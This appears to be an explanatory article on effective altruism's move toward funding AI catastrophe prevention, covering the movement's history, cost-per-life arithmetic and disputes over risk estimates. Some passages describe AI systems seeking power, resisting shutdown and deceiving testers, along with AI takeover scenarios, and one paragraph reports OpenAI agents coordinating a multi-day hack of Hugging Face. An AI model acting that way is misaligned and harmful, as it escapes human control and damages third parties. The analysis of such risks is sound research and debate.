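# Effective altruism and AI catastrophe: the case for funding it and the charge that speculation drives it

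## What effective altruism is and how AI became one of its main causes

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a loose set of organisations whose members try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and then give their own accordingly. It began with charity for the world's poorest people. Since the mid-2010s it has put a growing share of its funds and people into preventing advanced artificial intelligence from causing mass death, a permanent loss of human control, or extinction. People inside and outside the movement have argued about that choice ever since.

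### The founding idea

The moral idea behind effective altruism is older than the movement. In his 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", the philosopher Peter Singer imagined walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Almost everyone agrees that they ought to wade in, even if it ruins their clothes. Singer argued that people in rich countries are in much the same position every day, since a modest donation can save a life abroad. William MacAskill read the essay at 18, and *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way*, Quillette's critical history of the movement, traces his path to EA from there.

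In November 2009 MacAskill, his fellow Oxford philosopher Toby Ord and Ord's wife, Bernadette Young, launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to highly effective charities. Sixty-four people had joined within a year, according to the organization's *Our history*. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) compares the approach to a math problem of working out which causes save the most lives per dollar and funding those.

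Donors like these needed to know which charities to pick. GiveWell, founded in the United States in 2007 by Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, was already estimating what charities achieve per dollar and recommending a short list. In 2011 MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours, named for the rough number of hours in a working life, to give the same kind of advice about jobs. The two Oxford groups wanted a shared legal organization, and that December about seventeen people voted on its name. They chose "Centre for Effective Altruism" over names such as "Rational Altruist Community" and "Effective Utilitarian Community". MacAskill recalls in *The history of the term ‘effective altruism’* that the Centre was supposed to have no public presence and that he thought the idea too abstract to catch on.

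### Three tests for choosing a problem

Effective altruists look for the best charity working on a given problem, such as malaria, but they also compare very different problems to decide which to work on, which they call cause prioritisation. They usually apply three tests: scale (how many people a problem affects, and how badly), neglectedness (how little others are already doing about it) and tractability (how far extra effort would get). Coefficient Giving (2025), the largest EA-linked funder, uses "importance" for scale, and 80,000 Hours uses "solvable" for tractable.

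Bed nets show how the tests work. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) estimates that 8.4% of children in the Democratic Republic of the Congo die before the age of five, and that malaria contributes to around 56% of those deaths. The scale is therefore very large, with malaria playing a part in the death of nearly one child in twenty. Neglectedness depends on what others would do anyway. GiveWell and a co-funder are paying for 92 million insecticide-treated nets there, and GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* estimates that nobody else would have distributed 46 million of them. Tractability is the easiest test to apply, because nets are cheap and do a known job. GiveWell expects the $276 million grant to avert about 67,000 deaths, or one for roughly every $4,100.

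The three factors multiply. In a more exact version of the framework, each factor is a ratio, and the middle terms cancel:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The ratios are scale, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Neglectedness explains why effective altruists like obscure problems. A million dollars doubles the budget of a million-dollar field but adds only 0.1% to the budget of a billion-dollar one. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* assumes that if two problems are equally large and one gets ten times the resources, progress on that one will be roughly ten times harder.

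Multiplication also means that a problem can do poorly on one test and still come out on top. AI outranked developing-world health this way in 2016, when 80,000 Hours scored its ten most promising areas on a scale where two points stand for a factor of ten. Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* reports that risks from AI came first and developing-world health last, more than a thousandfold apart. The ranking depended on baseline assumptions, which readers could vary in a quiz. The figures for AI were also judgements about something that had never happened, whereas researchers can count child deaths and run trials of bed nets.

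### Two older strands: Oxford and the Bay Area

Worry about AI also predates EA. In 2002 Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who later directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published a paper on human extinction scenarios. Extinction is the central case of what he and others call existential risk, which also includes the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term prospects. A year later, in "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom argued that advanced technology could one day support an enormous number of lives across the reachable universe. By an estimate he called conservative, each second of delay in getting there loses a hundred trillion potential people. He still concluded that a utilitarian should put safety over speed, because delay loses only a tiny fraction of that future while extinction loses all of it.

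According to *History of effective altruism*, the paper had a lasting influence on longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority.

In the San Francisco Bay Area, meanwhile, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) were working on how to make a superhuman AI "Friendly", meaning that its goals would fit what humans want. Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking drew readers to the website LessWrong, and the rationalist community formed around it. Yudkowsky had used the phrase "effective altruist" in 2007, four years before the Oxford vote, and a commenter on MacAskill's history found a wiki page headed "EffectiveAltruism" from January 2003.

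Some of the people who shaped EA were reading about AI risk from the start, but they mostly did not fund it. The usual story, that a bed-net charity movement later discovered AI, is therefore roughly accurate about the movement's funding but less accurate about its people's interests. GiveWell (2010) published a blog post whose author saw "enormous risks and upsides" in AI and thought it a shame that many people laughed the subject off, but did not regard the Singularity Institute as a strong opportunity for a donor.

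### Karnofsky against the Singularity Institute, 2012

People kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the institute anyway. Karnofsky (2012) responded in May of that year with *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, which explained at length why GiveWell would not recommend it.

Karnofsky made three main objections. First, even if the institute built an AI whose goals a hundred brilliant people had checked and found safe, he put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can try them out in stages first. Second, he thought the institute had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. He argued that nearly all software works like this and that advanced AI could too, in which case designing safe agents was the more dangerous approach. Third,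 the institute's scenario needed many specific things to go a particular way, and he saw a better than 90% chance that its distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or close to meaningless.

Karnofsky also criticised the organisation itself, citing its lack of impressive endorsements and the theft of $118,803 in 2009, when its budget was $541,080. Its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, replied that he generally agreed, saying the complaints were either correct, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing.

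In the passage that matters most for the later argument over EA and AI, Karnofsky responded to supporters who often told him that the stakes were so high that even a tiny chance of the institute being right would justify a donation. He called this a form of Pascal's Mugging, after a puzzle in which a stranger gets your wallet by promising a reward so vast that even a minuscule chance of it seems worth paying for. He rejected the argument and pointed out that the institute's most prominent people did too. Although he had turned down the institute, its theory and this argument for funding it, the same post described reducing the risk of human extinction as a relatively high-potential cause for philanthropy.

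### The reversal of 2016

By then GiveWell's side project for unusual causes had grown into Open Philanthropy, a partnership with Good Ventures. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The project took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014, made its first grants for AI safety (research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm) in 2015, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). In 2016 Karnofsky announced that AI would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy and would get more senior staff time than any other focus area.

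Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term "transformative AI", which the field still uses, for AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system that only did science, but did it very fast, would count even if it did not resemble a human mind. Many writers use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a similar idea. Forecasts of when such AI will arrive are called "timelines", and "short timelines" put its arrival within a few years. Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, but he was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more.

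He then applied the three tests to AI in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. AI was an outlier on scale, with higher stakes than anything in the funder's work on US policy. It looked neglected, since few researchers and almost no large donors were working on the risks. Tractability had long been his biggest reservation, because the technology might be more than a century away and early work could easily be wasted. He was persuaded because some technical problems already looked workable and because philanthropy is good at growing young fields slowly.

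In 2012, Karnofsky had given heavy weight to the lack of worried experts and guessed that they had good reasons not to worry, perhaps the distinction between tools and agents. *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) explains that he changed his mind after getting to know AI researchers and watching how they received Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He concluded that no academic field was responsible for the question, so he could infer little from the experts' silence. He had also used to distrust any project that could not learn from quick feedback, but the history of philanthropy convinced him that careful reasoning sometimes works without it.

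The reversal did not rest on the tiny-chance argument he had rejected in 2012, since 10% is not a tiny chance. But the 10% was the chance that transformative AI would arrive, not that it would go wrong. He gave no number for a catastrophic accident, only a rough impression that the overall likelihood was not high but might be high enough to matter, given the stakes. This is reasoning about tail risk, an outcome that looks unlikely but is so bad that it can dominate a calculation of expected value. Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

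He also acknowledged that the technical advisers he had talked to most were close friends from GiveWell and EA circles, including Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, and he listed an "echo chamber" among his worries. His team sought out sceptics and held 25 conversations with AI researchers. It met fewer strong opponents than it had expected, though a few likely ones declined to talk.

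### From 2016 to the present

80,000 Hours has ranked AI as its top problem since 2016. The movement grew steadily until November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been the best-known figure in EA, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. The FTX Future Fund had started backing longtermist projects that year, and its staff resigned. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, describes several difficult years followed by a recent recovery.

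The turn to AI continued in 2025, when 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its proactive effort into helping the arrival of AGI go well, and would do little or no research into careers in unrelated areas. Its *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) calls this a bet that might not pay off, and acknowledges that other causes will get less attention. The original announcement referred to AGI by 2030. In early 2026 the organisation changed this to "within the next decade", because it now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than earlier.

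Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), the organization had worked mainly as outsourced staff for Good Ventures for most of its history, and it wanted a name that suited work with many donors. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the early AI grants "felt highly speculative at the time" and that he had doubted whether the work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought.

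### A movement without a leader

EA has no leader or spokesperson to set its position on AI, and the Centre for Effective Altruism supports the movement without directing it. But when a very large funder or the main careers adviser changes course, many people's plans change too. The Centre's head, Zachary Robinson, told AFP that AI safety gets the most emphasis at the moment but that it would be false to equate EA with it. eNCA also quotes a geneticist at an EA conference who at first found the movement's interest in AI off-putting.

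Outsiders often treat effective altruism (EA), the rationalist community, AI safety and longtermism as the same thing. EA is a movement about doing good, and many of its members give to malaria charities and never think about AI. The rationalist community cares first about reasoning well. It worried about AI early, but some of its members have no interest in charity. AI safety is a field of work, and many of its engineers and officials have no tie to EA. Longtermism is a philosophical view. People who reject it may still fear AI, because a catastrophe in ten years would kill people who are alive now, and those who accept it may work on pandemics instead. The same people are often involved in several of the four, which is why critics group them together and why members find that irritating.

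### The dispute

Defenders of the turn to AI say it follows from the same reasoning that led effective altruists to fund bed nets. They argue that the stakes are enormous, the chance of catastrophe is not negligible, few people are working on the problem, and some useful work is possible.

Critics object for different reasons. Some accept the method but say that the numbers going into it are too uncertain to justify directing so much money. Others think that the forecasts come from fear, something like religious faith, or ideology, and that the calculations were added afterwards. Some argue that rich donors manufacture the alarm to get AI regulated, a charge that Trump administration officials and allies took up in 2026. Others say that talk of godlike machines benefits the companies that sell them. And some object mainly that people whom malaria, poverty or existing AI systems are harming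 today lose out.

These charges need different evidence, because whether a forecaster is sincere or profits from a forecast doesn't settle whether the forecast is sound.

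## The case for putting AI catastrophe first

Effective altruists who put AI catastrophe ahead of malaria or poverty rely on four premises. AI that transforms society may arrive soon, it could go catastrophically wrong, few people are working to prevent that, and extra work would lower the risk. The first two premises concern the scale of the problem, the third its neglectedness, and the fourth its tractability.

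All four have to hold. If a catastrophe were certain but nobody could do anything about it, a donor would do better to buy bed nets.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the danger into six premises and put a probability on each. It covers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people.

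An AI system that plans well could be dangerous without being hostile to people. Most goals are easier to reach with more money, more computing power and less interference, so the system has a reason to acquire money and computing power and to avoid being switched off. This becomes a problem if its goals differ from the ones its developers intended. Developers find that hard to rule out because they reward a system for good results during training and do not choose its goals directly. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (Shulman and Thornley, 2024) describes a program that learned to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the stage. When researchers moved the coin, the program kept heading right.

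Carlsmith's percentages are conditional. Each one is the probability that a premise holds by 2070 if all the premises above it do.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
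| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Companies can have strong incentives to build a dangerous product even if nobody wants it to be dangerous. In Carlsmith's example, a maker who can only build flammable tables has an incentive to build them if people will buy tables. The remaining 20% on the premise about incentives is mostly for a future in which collections of specialised tools do the work and nobody needs planning agents, which is close to what Karnofsky expected in 2012.

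The 40% for difficulty is a compromise between two considerations. Carlsmith thinks it would be very hard to give an AI exactly the right goals, but a system with flawed goals may still behave well in the situations it actually meets, and testing should reveal many problems unless the system deceives its testers. He also expects smaller failures to come first and to prompt recalls, new laws and international agreements. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so damage on that scale would be far less severe than humanity losing control for good.

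Carlsmith asks readers to hold the figures "very lightly". When he put low and high estimates into the same formula, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also notes that the people he talks to most about the subject are friends and colleagues who already worry about it.

In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%. Faster AI progress alone can't easily explain the increase, because even if the first premise were certain, the product would rise only to about 8%. He must also have become more worried about a later step, or about routes to catastrophe that the six premises leave out.

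Some readers thought the original figure was too low. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* pointed out that 5% amounts to being 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects more specifically to how the report divides up the problem. Carlsmith lists the things that must go wrong for catastrophe to happen. He could instead have listed the things that must go right for humanity to make catastrophe extremely unlikely, in which case every extra condition would make safety look less likely. Carlsmith knew of the problem and wrote versions with fewer premises and with hopeful wording. They gave about the same answer, but he had made his numbers consistent across them, so the agreement is only weak evidence that the framing didn't distort his estimate.

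Carlsmith's report supports only part of the case for giving AI priority. He says he is not discussing which interventions could lower the risk or how they compare with work on other problems. The risk he estimates is that humanity permanently loses power, which could happen without everyone dying.

### The version that counts future people

The longtermist case builds on Bostrom's point that extinction would also prevent all the lives that might have followed. Toby Ord puts the existential risk from AI over the next century at 10%, not counting disasters from which humanity would eventually recover. Shulman and Thornley explain that he multiplies together a 50% chance that human-level AI is developed by 2120 and a 20% chance that it then leads to existential catastrophe.

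The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill give a calculation that shows how much future people can add. Their example, which a critical essay in Reboot quotes, concerns world government, but the same method applies to AI. A donor called Shivani thinks there is a 1% chance of a world government in the next century. She also thinks that $1 billion in grants would improve the average life under it by 0.1%, with a 0.1% chance that the improvement lasts until civilisation ends. If one quadrillion people are still to be born, the expected benefit is

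0.01 × 0.001 × 0.001 × 1,000,000,000,000,000 = 10 million lives

Shivani has only $10,000, a hundred-thousandth of $1 billion, so her share of the expected benefit is 100 lives saved, at $100 each. Nearly all of that benefit comes from counting a quadrillion future lives. If we count only the 8 billion people alive today, the same $10,000 saves less than a thousandth of a life in expectation.

Many people don't accept that it is a terrible loss if someone is never born. Shulman and Thornley also think the argument would justify too much. If the future matters this much, governments should demand extreme sacrifices from people alive now for tiny reductions in risk. For example, they could cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation, but voters in a democracy would not keep supporting that.

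### The version that counts only people alive now

Carl Shulman, who advised Open Philanthropy, and Elliott Thornley, who was at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, are both close to the movement. They use the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution to argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even if future generations don't matter at all.

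A global catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Ord's figures for AI (10%), engineered pandemics (3%) and nuclear war (5%) combine to about 17% over a century, or 1.85% over a decade. On these figures, the average American would have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley then propose a package of measures against all three dangers. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The steps from there are:

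1. At least 5 billion of a world population of under 9 billion would die, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest value in the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years, because the benefit arrives late, leaves $646 billion.

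About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive. Their share is worth $517 billion, still more than the package costs.

The result depends heavily on the 0.1-point figure, which Shulman and Thornley don't derive. They ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds like ours and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. On their cautious assumptions, the package would only break even if it reduced the risk by about 0.06 points. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate, which would make the package an easy choice, but that estimate is also a judgement.

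Passing this test is also much easier than saving lives as cheaply as bed nets do. The agencies treat $7 million as a reasonable price for saving an American life, while GiveWell expects its Congolese net grant to save a life for about $4,100. Charities can save lives so cheaply because they work where people are very poor. Quillette puts the cost of saving a life in the poorest countries at about 180 times less than in the United States or Britain.

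A donor who cares about everyone alive should count everyone the package might save. Lowering the chance of 5 billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million lives in expectation. At a cost of $400 billion, that is $80,000 per life, or $16,000 if the reduction is 0.5 points. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, the package is a good buy for the American government but a worse one than bed nets for a donor who counts only present lives. The AI part might be far more cost-effective, since it accounts for at most $10 billion of the total, but they don't estimate its effect separately.

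### What it costs to save a life

Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, and that $1 billion spent on AI safety lowers the chance of it by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. The money then saves 800,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each. If it lowers the chance by only 0.001 points, it saves 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each.

| Fall in risk from $1 billion | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
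|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| 0.003 percentage points | 240,000 | about $4,200 |
| 0.001 percentage points | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| 0.0001 percentage points | 8,000 | $125,000 |

GiveWell's charities fall in the middle of that range. *Our Top Charities* (2025) lists the average cost per life saved with the money GiveWell directed in 2022–2024: $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for seasonal malaria medicine, $4,500 for payments that encourage childhood vaccination, and $5,500 for bed nets. To match them, $1 billion spent on AI safety would have to lower the risk by 0.0023 to 0.0036 percentage points.

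Nobody has measured whether spending on AI safety reduces the risk of catastrophe. Researchers can give malaria medicine to some villages and not others and compare deaths, but they can't compare this century with and without AI safety funding. In Shulman and Thornley's imagined worlds, AI safety easily beats the malaria charities if $1 billion prevents a catastrophe in one world out of 10,000, but loses to them if it prevents one in only one world out of 100,000. Intuition probably can't distinguish between those two odds.

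GiveWell's figures are also estimates. It hopes to report this year on why malaria hasn't declined despite more than $1 billion in GiveWell funding for prevention. But many high-quality studies have found that the malaria programmes work. If GiveWell's figures were off by a factor of two or three, that would be a serious error, but the AI figure could be off by a factor of a hundred without anyone knowing.

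Defenders can reply that the required effect is small next to the total risk. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, AI safety matches the malaria charities as long as $1 billion removes about one part in 3,000 of that risk. A field that couldn't achieve that would be doing very badly. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the 10% is about right, that the catastrophe would kill everyone, and that safety spending does more good than harm.

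If future people count, uncertainty about how well the money works hardly matters. With a quadrillion lives at stake, even the 0.001-point reduction saves 10 billion of them, at ten cents each, and AI would still rank first if the true effect were thousands of times smaller. This calculation is open to the objection Karnofsky called Pascal's Mugging. The longtermist argument also depends on a disputed view about unborn people, while the present-day argument needs an estimate of effectiveness that nobody has.

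### Coefficient Giving's reasons for moving faster

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, has decided not to wait for better estimates. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a post by the head of its grantmaking in both areas, gives two main reasons for urgency.

One argument for putting AI catastrophe first is that transformative AI may come sooner than many experts used to expect, possibly within a few years. The post's author moved to shorter timelines because of rapid progress in capabilities, the rise of AI agents that write software, the leading companies' revenue growth, and daily use of AI. Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, changed his view in a similar way. In the organization's March letter, he describes starting each of the last few years half expecting progress to slow down and being wrong each time. He now sees continued fast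 progress as the default, although he adds in a footnote that such extrapolation can also drive bubbles.

The other reason to spend on AI now is that Coefficient Giving expects new donors to enter the field, though it doesn't know how many or when. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so Coefficient Giving thinks a grant today is worth more than the same grant in two years, because the earlier grant prepares the recipient to use the later money well. This argument about when to spend on AI would persuade only someone who already thinks AI is the right cause.

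The post also says that "most of our work is worth doing even under long timelines". If so, a wrong forecast would waste only part of the money. The claim is plausible for some of the grants. Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds, studies how to keep AI systems under control, and its chief scientist helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack of the company Hugging Face. Work on failures that have already happened is useful regardless of when transformative AI arrives. The claim is less plausible for the speed of the grantmaking. Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations and cut approval steps, and it approved $10 million for a new institute of mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation. If transformative AI is decades away, more careful checking would have done little harm. The post doesn't say which grants depend on short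 timelines, although one of Coefficient Giving's teams plans specifically for them.

Coefficient Giving is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, up from $351 million in 2025. Berger's letter had warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically this year.

This growth weakens the premise that AI safety is neglected. Ord estimated that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing existential risk from AI in 2020, a figure Shulman and Thornley cite. One funder now gives at least twenty times as much, on a somewhat broader definition. If returns fall in proportion to resources, as 80,000 Hours assumes, an extra dollar today achieves about a twentieth of what it did then. Coefficient Giving thinks the work has become more tractable because better AI systems give safety researchers more to experiment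 on. That could offset some of that decline, but nobody has shown how much.

### From near-certain doom to global health first

Effective altruists who agree that AI is dangerous disagree widely about how dangerous it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, are at the most pessimistic end. "It" is superintelligence, an AI smarter and more capable than humans. A LessWrong *Book Review* explains that the title means everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence in circumstances and with methods like today's. The reviewer agrees, except that he would say everyone "probably" dies.

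Yudkowsky was already pessimistic by 2022. In an April Fool's Day post that year, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" because humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem or even try very hard (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

The book got a mixed reception among people who share its general concern. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found it more accessible than the authors' earlier work but significantly less coherent. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, recalls that when he was making AI grants, he asked MIRI why he should fund it instead of its better-connected rivals, and MIRI answered that it had "moral clarity". Alexander describes most people in AI safety, himself included, as uncertain and confused.

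MacAskill's review was more critical. He found the arguments worse than he had expected. He also thought the book's proposed worldwide halt was very unlikely to happen and could backfire if governments handled it badly. For example, stopping the leading companies might let others catch up, leaving more competitors in the race when development resumed. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied in *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MacAskill elaborated in the comments. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at "high, but not extremely high (e.g. 1%-40%)", and gave 1–10% on a podcast. He favours an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach that combines technical research with regulation and ways of slowing AI down at the most dangerous stage.

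Their main disagreement is about whether people can learn to control AI in stages. MacAskill expects humans to align a system somewhat below human level, then use its help to align a slightly stronger one, and so on. Bensinger thinks this will fail once an AI becomes able to take over. He compares it to trusting a general because his army grows by only one soldier a day. Tests of the general while he is too weak to stage a coup are a poor guide to what he will do once he is strong enough, however slowly the army grows.

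The disagreement matters to donors because it changes what is worth funding. If Bensinger is right, most safety research won't be enough to save anyone, and the useful work is campaigning for a halt. If MacAskill is right, many modest projects each lower the risk a little, and campaigning for a halt may put people off. He describes meeting someone who could double the philanthropic money going to AI safety but who dismissed the field because they thought it meant stopping AI development. He also leans slightly towards thinking that faster AI progress is good at the moment, because it would give society an earlier warning. Both fear an AI takeover, but they disagree about whether slowing AI down today would reduce the risk, so a donor who funds the wrong approach could make the problem worse.

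Abi Olvera, who came to effective altruism while working as a diplomat, writes in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (2026) that those who think AI is more than 50% likely to kill everyone are a "loud minority". She says most of the people she knows in AI safety work on concrete problems such as cybersecurity, computer chips and export controls. She suspects that more of the loud minority than admit it think the risk is smaller and express certainty to make people act. She bases this on conversations and gives no names or numbers. Her suspicion doesn't fit Yudkowsky and Soares very well, since they defend their position at length. Olvera adds that AI safety is becoming a separate movement.

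Many effective altruists still put global health first. The 2023 essay in Quillette defends that choice with the reasons the movement has always given, that global health is neglected and that cheap measures do a great deal of good. Someone can accept Carlsmith's 10% estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe and still give to GiveWell if they doubt that another dollar would do much to reduce that risk.

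Pedersen and Moss (2025), in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, surveyed about 1,850 people in the movement on how they would rank its causes. AI risk was a top priority for 35% and global health and poverty for 30%, and about 70% rated each of them at or near the top. People more deeply involved in the movement favored AI more. They would give 39% of the movement's resources to longtermist causes and 30% to causes that help people in the near term, while less involved respondents would give 30% to longtermist causes and 46% to near-term ones.

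Respondents who agreed that the very long-term future matters most also tended to rate AI higher. That suggests many supporters rely on the longtermist version of the argument, even though they could make the case without it. A reader objected that many people worry about AI because they expect trouble within ten years. The survey can't fully separate the two motives, partly because its category for longtermist spending also included global catastrophic risks. Someone worried only about people alive today could reasonably have chosen that category.

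## The objection that the estimates are too weak to steer money

A donor who ranks AI catastrophe against malaria needs to know how likely the catastrophe is and how much a grant would reduce that likelihood. Nobody has measured the effect of grants, and some critics who otherwise accept effective altruism's method think the estimates of the likelihood are just as weak. Other critics accept the pessimists' high probabilities but argue that such high probabilities weaken the longtermist case.

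### Where a probability can come from

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic of an estimate in only three ways: by pointing to similar past events, by deducing it from a reliable theory, or by offering a judgement and asking for trust. They think all three fail for human extinction by AI.

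Car insurers have records of many accidents, and comparing a driver with a different group might change an estimate by 20%. There is no such record for extinction by AI. People have tried comparing it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that a trend line of deaths from AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that this estimate would apply only to current technology.

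Astronomers can use theory to estimate the risk of asteroid impacts larger than any observed. They have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can work out how much rarer impacts become as their energy rises and extend the curve to larger ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government. Some forecasters estimate how much computing power a human-level AI would need by assuming that it matches the brain, but they can't use that estimate to work out whether people would stay in control of the AI.

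The remaining possible basis for the estimates is judgement. Superforecasters have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that these forecasters' methods work in areas such as geopolitics. But if a forecaster with an excellent record on elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, that record would be no reason to believe the prediction.

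A good track record is also weak evidence that someone can forecast rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Telling with confidence which is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

This thought experiment shows that track records can't distinguish a 1% risk from a one-in-a-million risk. The problem is smaller for the figures effective altruists usually quote. A forecaster who kept saying 10% when the truth was 1% would have a visibly poor record after about a hundred questions. But those questions would have to resemble AI catastrophe, and none do, so the lack of comparable events is the more important half of the argument.

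### Twelve reviews of one report

If forecasters are guessing, well-informed people's estimates should differ widely. Open Philanthropy asked reviewers of Carlsmith's report to assign their own probabilities to his premises, and twelve agreed to have the results published.

The last column of the table compares each estimate with malaria charities. $1 billion has to lower the risk by about 0.003 percentage points to save lives as cheaply as GiveWell's top charities do. The calculation assumes that the catastrophe kills everyone, which Carlsmith's definition doesn't require.

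| Reviewer | Chance that such AI is possible by 2070 | Chance of catastrophe by 2070 | Share of the risk $1 billion must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 85% | over 77% | 1 in 26,000 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 65% | 1 in 22,000 |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 30% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 12% | 1 in 4,000 |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 9% | 1 in 3,000 |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 3.5% | 1 in 1,200 |
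| David Wallace | 10% | 2% | 1 in 670 |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 2% | 1 in 670 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 0.5% | 1 in 170 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 0.4% | 1 in 130 |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99% | under 0.001% | more than all of it |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 0.00002% | more than all of it |

The highest estimate is almost four million times the lowest. Even without the two highest and the two lowest, the estimates range from 0.4% to 30%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares calls Carlsmith's report clear and well reasoned but its 5% estimate much too low. Soares and Thorstad roughly agree on how likely such AI is by 2070, but Soares puts the chance that it will be hard to make safe at 95% and Thorstad puts it at 0.1%.

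Some reviewers reached the same total for opposite reasons. Wallace, a philosopher, reached 2% mainly because he doubted that anyone could build such systems by 2070. The software engineer also reached 2%, but thought the systems very likely and gave only a 10% chance that they would do a trillion dollars of damage.

Rapid AI progress since then is mostly evidence about whether such systems are possible. If Wallace had been certain they were possible but kept his other answers, his total would have been about 17%, and Thorstad's would have been 0.00003% on the same assumption. New evidence about capabilities can therefore raise some sceptics' estimates a lot without bringing the two ends of the range much closer together.

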